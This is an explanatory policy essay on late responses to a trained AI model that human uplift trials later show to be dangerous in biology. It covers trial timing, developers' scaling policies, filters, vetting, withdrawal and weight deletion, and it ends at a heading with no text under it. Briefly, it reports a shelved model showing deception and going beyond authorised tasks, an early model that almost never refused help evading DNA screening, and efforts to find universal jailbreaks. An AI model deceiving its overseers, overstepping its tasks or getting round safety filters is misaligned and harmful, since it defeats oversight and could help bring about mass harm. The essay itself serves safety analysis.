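# What to do with a trained AI model when human trials later show it is too dangerous

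## How evidence of danger can arrive after training has finished

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains one by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of numbers and gradually adjusting those numbers until the output is good. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

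The best AI models can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and some of the answers could help a person make a weapon. One proposed rule would stop a model's training once somebody has shown that the model is dangerous enough in this respect. The level of demonstrated danger at which the rule applies is its halt threshold. However, the strongest demonstrations come from experiments with human participants, which are slow, so the model may be finished and in daily use before the results are in. It is then too late to stop training, and someone has to decide what to do with the model's files.

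Researchers usually measure a model's danger by its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. A human uplift trial measures uplift by comparing participants who have the model with participants who don't. The best trials assign the model at random, as drug trials do with treatments, so that talent and experience are spread about equally between the groups.

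Such trials take a lot of work, so developers rely mostly on quicker signs of danger, called proxy evidence. They give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of exam questions or exercises, and compare its score with that of human experts. Or they hire specialists to try to get dangerous help out of it, which is called red-teaming. People disagree about whether a high benchmark score means that a real person could do more harm with the model's help.

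Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two levels of danger, CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological), that give an idea of what a halt threshold might look like. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic concedes that many models already meet a very literal reading of CB-2, since they make such groups generally more productive. Neither definition contains a number, so anyone who wanted to use "significantly help" as a legal trigger would have to specify how much help counts and how to measure it.

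### A rule that exists only as a proposal

No international agreement in force appears to require a halt to training when a model shows a set amount of uplift. That rule is only a proposal, and even the more detailed treaty drafts use a different trigger. The *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty against superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, sets limits on the computation used in training. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those above 10²⁴. For post-training, the later refinement of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, also recommends a treaty with a computation threshold.

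A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so a rule triggered by computation need never come too late. But computation is a crude proxy for the danger people fear, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they could help a would-be poisoner. Uplift tracks that danger much more closely, but nobody can measure it until there is at least a partly trained model for participants to use. Much of the argument over late responses comes from this trade-off.

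Neither kind of rule is close to adoption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), the full version of the MIRI proposal, says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by the international lawyers Koh and Walton, was still calling for urgent legal work on the subject. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says it is also unclear what should have to happen before governments relax the limits. It surveys existing agreements, lists possible conditions and makes a recommendation.

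The nearest thing to a working halt threshold was Anthropic's pledge, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that language in February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also report one of Anthropic's own reasons for the change, that a company required to pause when it crosses a threshold has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it. This incentive matters for any halt rule, and the obvious remedy is evidence that the company does not control and cannot easily explain away. A large randomised trial is about the best such evidence, but also about the slowest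 to arrive.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

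Between June 26 and August 22 the laboratory held 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Participants got safety training, a short course in using AI models and a statement of each goal, but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

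The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

That result is reassuring but fragile, because it rests on only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the two success rates, which is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubling them. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Given how few succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

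Other results lean mildly the other way. More of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each reached by a larger share of the AI group. Because the main result provided so little evidence, they later fitted a model that pools all the tasks. It puts the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results support neither the conclusion that the AI was useless nor a claim that it had a large effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

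Even so, the result changed forecasters' estimates of the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict how the trial would turn out. The median guess was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Once the forecasters learned the outcome, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7%, they said, if a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without. People who work on this risk do treat such trials as relevant evidence, so it matters when the results arrive.

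### Why it took so long

The laboratory work took eight weeks, but the whole trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, describes this work in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and find 153 people who could come in five days a week. The trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti does not regard money as the main obstacle, since one well-known biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. The greater difficulty is finding people who can run a trial of this kind.

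Smaller trials can also be slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab, and states that such studies "can take months to plan and run".

Righetti observes that four new frontier models launched while the Active Site participants were working in the lab. The AI group got two of them during the trial, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Adding them was sensible if the aim was to learn what AI in general could do for novices that summer, but it makes the result hard to use in a halt rule. The 5.2% figure comes from a changing set of models from three companies, so a regulator could not have used it to order any one of those companies to stop training a particular model.

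### How a reassuring result goes out of date

Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026, about six months after the trial's last session. Six days later, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model several releases newer than any in the trial. A legislator who cited the trial that spring as proof that AI does not help novices build viruses would have been making a defensible claim about the models of mid-2025, but the trial could not show whether the same was true of the model Anthropic's staff were already using.

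Anthropic (2026) described the same problem when it announced its revised safety policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial in the hope of settling the question, but found the results ambiguous, particularly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

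A reanalysis published in November 2026 by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND gives some idea of how much might have changed. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one of the core tasks using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before starting the hands-on work in that task, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, a problem that a person can solve entirely at a computer.

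The original paper counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so poor hands-on technique seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had ordered several options at once, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% out of 56. Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, when participants were choosing materials and the models often gave bad advice. The researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and also cope better with badly written questions.

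This does not show that a repeat of the trial would find large uplift. Nobody can know how the participants with the wrong materials would have fared with the right ones, and those who chose well may have been more able. The finding also concerns only one of three tasks, and a novice has to pass all three. Having seen the 2025 result, the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted only 7% success with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. But they made those predictions before the reanalysis came out, and it removes one of the better reasons for expecting slow change. Better models remove the barrier where it was wrong advice, whereas better advice would have done little about a lack of manual skill.

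A slow trial can still produce a valid warning about a model, even though the developer finished that model long ago and may have built several successors since. If the trial finds that last year's model gives novices dangerous help, this year's model very probably does too, so the finding is still useful to a government. A finding that last year's model gives no such help is weak evidence about this year's model.

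### Evidence that comes faster

Developers can get evidence from human trials more quickly if participants do no laboratory work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two uplift trials in which participants produced only text. In one, biologists at PhD level with no weapons background had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Ten participants with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would count as notable, so the Mythos Preview result was an improvement but still far from that threshold.

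In the other trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to draw up a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded from this trial and from red-teaming that the model had not reached CB-2. It wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

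These samples are small. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, so the newer Opus 4.6 appeared to be less helpful than the older model. However, the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to spread the work over. It is also unclear how much a written plan is worth. Anthropic stresses that even experts would face a large gap between a perfect plan and a working virus.

That gap is a serious problem for a halt rule. Eight days after the Active Site paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which novices worked through biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. So within a fortnight, one careful trial had found a fourfold effect and another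 had found no significant effect. A rule that allowed computer-based trials as evidence might have halted training in February 2026, while one that required laboratory trials would have let it continue.

Even the short trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through training. In principle, this solves the timing problem, because researchers can test a snapshot while training continues. But they must then show that the snapshot is as capable as the finished model. Anthropic did so by comparing scores on automated tests, which are proxy evidence. That inference may be fairly safe for a trial of a few days, but an eight-week trial needs a snapshot at least eight weeks old, and the inference becomes weaker with every week of further training.

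### Twenty-two days

Outside testers have even less time. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's independent assessment had begun 22 days earlier, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions SecureBio received had different safeguards but the same underlying model, so the model already had its biology capabilities on the first day of testing.

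The table compares those dates with the dates of a hypothetical trial that copies Active Site's and starts on the day SecureBio got access. This generously assumes that the year of preparation is already finished and that the laboratory, the staff and all the participants are ready.

| Date | Day | GPT-6.2 Astra | Imaginary eight-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | 0 | SecureBio gets access | First session |
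| October 30 | 4 | SecureBio sends preliminary findings | End of week one |
| November 6 | 11 | OpenAI supplies updated versions | End of week two |
| November 13 | 18 | SecureBio delivers its final report | End of week three |
| November 17 | 22 | Public release | Week four has just begun |
| December 22 | 57 | Five weeks on the market | Last session |
| June 20, 2027 | 237 | Seven months on the market | Publication, at Active Site's pace |

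The date in the last row is the least firm, because a developer or regulator could see the results well before the public does, and a practised team would write them up faster. Neither would change the row for November 17, when the participants would still have five weeks of laboratory work ahead of them.

During the 22 days, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier OpenAI models, also without external filters, had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version, which refused every request. SecureBio also found that the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, on which experts score about 22%. The schedule left no time for an experiment on whether the model makes novices better at laboratory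 work.

Righetti accepts that a trial for every model is infeasible, so he proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, to show how far to trust the quick tests in between. He limits the idea to releases that a company can still reverse. He also suggests a trial that never stops, with new participants joining as new models appear. Either would shorten the wait, but each new group of participants would still need eight weeks. If companies continue to leave only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release, the results for any particular model will usually arrive after its release. A government that waits for the trial will be dealing with a finished model. The alternative is an early halt, in which the government acts on proxy evidence or a forecast and stops training before the dangerous model is complete.

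### What is left to do with a finished model

A late response is any measure that a developer or government applies to a model after its training is complete. There are four main ones, and they can be combined.

Withholding deployment means releasing the model to no one outside the developer or only to vetted users. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, mainly because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems. Biological risks did not drive the decision.

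A model is worth stealing even if no customer can use it. Weight security means measures that stop outsiders, insiders or states from taking a copy of the weights.

A company can also restrict internal use, meaning use by its own staff, contractors and automated systems, by limiting who may run the model and for what. Withholding a model from the public does not by itself restrict internal use. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card.

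Deletion is the most drastic of the four. It means destroying every copy of the weights that the developer holds, including backups and checkpoints (intermediate copies saved during training).

All of them assume that the developer has not published the weights. Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have put their models' weights online for anyone to download. People who have downloaded the weights can keep running their copies even if the developer locks its servers, bars its staff from accessing the model and wipes its own disks.

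## The case for keeping the model and limiting who can use it

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, outsiders can use the model only by sending it requests. The developer can block some requests, turn away some customers or switch the model off altogether. This control is the main reason for keeping a model even after a trial has shown it to be dangerous. A would-be poisoner who can't get an answer from the model gains nothing from it, and everyone else can go on using it. The argument fails if somebody steals the weights or the developer's own staff misuse them, but those dangers call for separate precautions.

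A developer that destroyed the model would also lose its benefits, which can be large. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had sped up parts of its protein designers' work on new drugs about tenfold. Using design software but no human help, the model produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from the weaker Opus models about 80% of the time.

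In one launch test, the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to carry gene therapies into cells. Although nobody had trained them for the task, Mythos-class models did better than AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. Anthropic presents this result as both a promise and a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer therefore can't expect to destroy the harmful ability and keep the useful one. If it wants the model's help with gene therapies, it has to keep the model and control who can use it and for what.

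Anthropic's chief executive similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. So far the evidence for this comes mostly from computer security, where Anthropic's partners have used Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software.

### Releasing first and testing later

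Luca Righetti, whose essay for METR proposed a regular series of large trials, also explains why it might be reasonable to run a trial after a release. If a company releases a model without publishing its weights, and a trial later finds that the safeguards are too weak, the company can still tighten them. The public will have faced a higher risk for a few months, which may be tolerable if misuse in that period is unlikely.

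Righetti names three situations in which the argument fails: the company cannot roll back the release, as with published weights; the danger is so great that even a few months of it would be intolerable; or the wait for the next trial is too long.

There is good evidence that a company can roll back a release quickly when it has kept the weights. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. It got its last reply shortly before 9:58 that evening and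 an error message at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

However, Anthropic cut off everyone, although the order applied only to foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored public access on July 1, after the government lifted the order. The concern was software security, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of phrasing requests that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, and Anthropic's tests later showed that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. The episode is encouraging for a government that wants a dangerous model off the market quickly, but less so for one that wants to keep it available only to trusted people, because that requires knowing who the users are.

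It is harder to be confident about the other two conditions. With two trials a year, a model released just after one of them could be on sale for six months before the next. The forecasters who predicted the Active Site result give a rough idea of the risk over that time. They said a repeat that found large uplift would raise their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 by half a percentage point. Over six months, that would be a quarter of a percentage point, or one chance in 400. This calculation is crude, since the forecasters had in mind AI in general and presumably expected companies to use some safeguards. But one chance in 400 of a major outbreak is a large risk to take to keep a product on the market while somebody tests it. Righetti's argument is much stronger for a model that gives slight uplift than for one that gives a lot, and nobody knows before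 the trial which kind a model is.

His partial answer is that companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The filters some companies now use against questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started building safeguards only after a bad result would have to choose between switching the model off for months and leaving it on with weak protection.

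### Anthropic's written procedure, and its removal

In 2025, section 6.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Version 2.2) set out what the company would do if a model turned out to be too dangerous for its safeguards. A model that reached the policy's first biological threshold, which was close to what Anthropic now calls CB-1, needed the ASL-3 protections, which combined strong barriers to misuse with enough security to keep out most thieves less capable than a determined state. If testing could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would act as though it had. Slow trials therefore mattered less, because the company would apply the protections while the evidence was still unclear.

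Section 6.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed those protections before they were ready. It would first find a faster or simpler substitute that gave the same level of assurance. For a model in public use, it could block certain responses, make its automatic monitoring more sensitive or have a weaker model answer questions in the dangerous field. It could also move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, had to approve the plan and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A footnote added that if several measures met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers.

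If no substitute was good enough and Anthropic could not prevent misuse, it would withdraw the model, replace it with one below the threshold, and bring the original back once the protections were ready. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to keep a model, however dangerous, as long as it could secure the weights. Anthropic also predicted in the policy that it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model.

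As the last step, Anthropic would not train a model as capable as the dangerous one, or more so, until the security standard was in place. It would monitor each new model during training and pause if the model became as capable as the dangerous one. Another footnote made this rule much narrower by allowing training to continue once security was adequate, even if the company had not solved the problem of misuse. Anthropic could thus have had a model too dangerous to release and gone on training a stronger one, provided that it secured both adequately.

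The procedure was also incomplete. For a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme, the policy said only that Anthropic expected to need a higher level of protection, which it would describe in a later update.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no equivalent of the section 6.2 procedure. The table shows what happened to each step.

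| Step in Version 2.2 | Position in Version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Use substitute safeguards until the full ones are ready | No separate procedure, but a promise to keep filters, vetting and security at least as strong as they are now |
| Withdraw the model and put a weaker one in its place | No fixed duty, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in deployment |
| Delete the weights if the company cannot secure them | Absent |
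| Pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | A duty to delay only for models that reach the threshold for automating AI research, and only in certain competitive situations |

The last row matters most for biological weapons. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if, for example, it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But this commitment covers only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. It would not cover a model that made it easy to build a virus but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic has not promised to pause in that case, though an April 2026 revision made explicit that it is free to do so.

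Anthropic also revised CB-2, the higher biological threshold, whose previous wording, read literally, many models already met. Since May 26, 2026, a model meets the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. This definition is more useful, but a trial to test it would need teams of experts, and Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run than the one with novices. If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

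### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

Besides the incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding measures into the second group.

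Williams and Freund, who at first took a rather negative view of the change, think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. People notice when a company stops selling its best product, and they will not react the same way to a report in which it concludes that the risk is high and explains why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone.

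They nevertheless came to accept the main argument. Keeping the promise would have forced Anthropic to fall behind its rivals or use the exception in the small print, and the exception would have encouraged it to play down the risk of its own models. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection.

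Anthropic has since partly addressed the point about laws. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation for the leading developers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers rules that block the training and deployment of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Such a law would restore much of what the company gave up in February and would also apply to its competitors. Until one passes, Anthropic decides whether to withdraw a dangerous model from its customers, unless the government finds another power to use, as it did in June.

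### Stricter rules on paper at OpenAI and Meta

Other developers' written rules for the most dangerous models have been stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model.

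Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework has its own Critical level, for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe and whose risk the company cannot reduce. Meta would stop developing such a model, allow only a small number of experts to use it, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. One level down, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. Neither company's framework requires it to delete a finished model, so even a model at the top level would probably be kept, with only a few people able to use it.

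OpenAI has since given two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, and still released both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in December that its own results support the rating. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

A Critical rating does not keep a finished model off the market. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI could release a model rated Critical after specifying the safeguards it needs and putting them in place. The rating and the release alone do not show whether OpenAI did this or changed the rule first. The difference matters to anyone who wants to write a halt threshold into law, because a halt rule that a company can satisfy by designing better filters is in practice a condition on release.

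The precedent is also about hacking, so it may not apply to biology. A software company can repair a flaw that an AI model has found, and defenders who have the same model may find the flaw first. Protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer than fixing software. With good filters in place, a government might reasonably accept a model rated Critical for cybersecurity but not one rated Critical for biology.

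### One model for the public and for vetted users

The clearest example of limited access in biology is the model that Anthropic released in June in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same weights but different filters, which are separate AI systems that check what people ask and what the model answers. When a filter on Fable 5 detected a request about biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch on any topic.

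Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it feared that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research without mentioning a weapon.

That fear had a basis in the company's own tests, which showed that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone trying to make a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic finished the model, judged it dangerous in biology on the evidence it had, and sold it to the public with most of its biology capabilities switched off. A halt threshold set at that level of danger would have required the company to stop training. It chose a late response instead, and no trial like Active Site's delayed the launch.

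That choice made the model less useful to legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology and chemistry would go to an older model. The filters flagged questions from people asking what their blood tests meant, students learning basic biology and doctors with clinical questions. On August 7 Anthropic introduced new filters that, in its tests, sent about 85% fewer biology questions to another model. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

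The people most able to use a dangerous model to develop new treatments ask the questions that look most like a weapon-maker's, which complicates the argument for keeping the model for the sake of medicine. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists cannot make without growing the germ they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on snake venom. A filter that looks only at the question cannot reliably tell a medical researcher from a weapon-maker, because both may ask the same thing.

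Vetting is meant to solve this by checking who the user is. Anthropic planned to start by giving a small number of researchers from life science organisations access to Fable 5 without the biology filters. It later set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several of its models with more permissive filters. If such programmes grow, they would recover much of the medical value. But they also create accounts worth stealing, and a weapons programme with a respectable laboratory as cover might pass the checks. Anthropic warns that skilled adversaries know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

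Anthropic could also have kept the model from the public entirely until its filters were more precise. Anthropic estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The laboratory work in a human trial takes about as long, so a company with a trial already prepared could have run one during the delay.

### Holding a model back before anyone depends on it

Companies sometimes hold back a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The problems included deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks, so this case did not involve biological risk either. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model from the same family, went on sale about seven weeks later.

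Anthropic went further in November. In the essay that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause lasts until the filters improve and has delayed some launches. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but investors evidently did not think the delays would ruin the company.

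These cases show that developers will accept some loss to withhold a model, and will do so based on quick tests. They are weaker evidence of what developers would do after a slow human trial. Both companies acted before release, when no customer had built anything on the model. By the time a trial ends, hospitals and software firms may depend on the model, and the company has months of revenue to lose. The only large withdrawal of a model already on sale came in June, on a government's order.

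### Help that nobody can take back

A company can switch off a model but cannot recover the answers the model has already given. Someone who had used a released model to write a good plan for making a virus would still have the plan after the company withdrew the model, and could share it. Being able to withdraw a model in under five hours is of limited use if the company only decides to do so seven months after launch.

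Withdrawing the model would still do some good. Making a virus takes more than a plan, and the Active Site participants needed help with one practical problem after another for eight weeks. Someone who lost access halfway through would lose the model's help with any later problems. Withdrawal would therefore be most effective against people who are still working, though it wouldn't affect those who already have what they need.

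The company could also search its records for customers who had asked suspicious questions, but the records may be gone. Anthropic requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and then deletes it in almost all cases. If a trial started on launch day and took eight weeks, most of the first month's records would be deleted before the last laboratory session. By the time the trial showed that the model was dangerous, the company might be unable to find out who had misused it. Keeping records longer would help, but it would reduce customers' privacy.

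Until the withdrawal, safety depends on the filters, which have to work every time. Suppose a determined person has one chance in 1,000 of getting past them on each attempt. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can close an account long before the thousandth. But a person who finds a trick that works can usually reuse it and can tell others about it.

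Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. Outsiders found none in over 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The company says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and it aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

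That is a sensible aim for fraud and hacking, where the damage grows with the number of attacks. In biology, a single group that succeeds once may cause a disaster. But one answer that gets past the filters will rarely be enough for that group to succeed. A novice needs dozens of useful answers over several weeks, and each one is another chance for the company to notice. The filters therefore only have to keep anybody from getting reliable help for long enough to finish the job, which is easier than stopping every dangerous answer. Only a universal jailbreak, or something close to it, would defeat them.

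The search for such methods is being automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. The company declared that goal met in October 2026, ahead of schedule. This gives Anthropic a better chance of finding weaknesses before attackers do. It also suggests that a well-funded attacker could soon use another developer's model to search for them without needing hundreds of skilled people.

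After a bad trial result, a developer might also have to withdraw newer models, because switching off only the tested one would achieve almost nothing if its successors were already on sale. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a replacement model below the threshold, and if the result came late, the newest model that qualified might be more than a year old. Customers would then have good reason to move to a competitor whose model was as capable as the withdrawn ones and had never been through a trial.

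## The case for deleting the weights

When a developer withdraws a model, people can no longer use it through the company's servers, but the weights that make it dangerous still exist. Once the developer deletes them, nobody can steal, leak or sell them, and no employee can run them without permission. Deletion also removes the need for filters that work every time and guards who stay alert for years.

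Deletion offers the most protection against people who could never train such a model themselves. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids almost all the expense of training. Once the weights are deleted, anyone who wants that model's help with a weapon has to build an equivalent or wait for someone else to release one.

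A small risk of theft also adds up over time. If thieves had a 2% chance of success each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Deletion also binds the company's future leaders and owners, who could not bring the model back by rewriting a policy. If the company only promises to keep the model locked away, the next chief executive, the next owner or, if the company fails, whoever buys its assets could break that promise. Anthropic has already dropped its written procedure for dangerous models, and a later board could drop a promise of secure storage just as easily.

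### Who has argued for it

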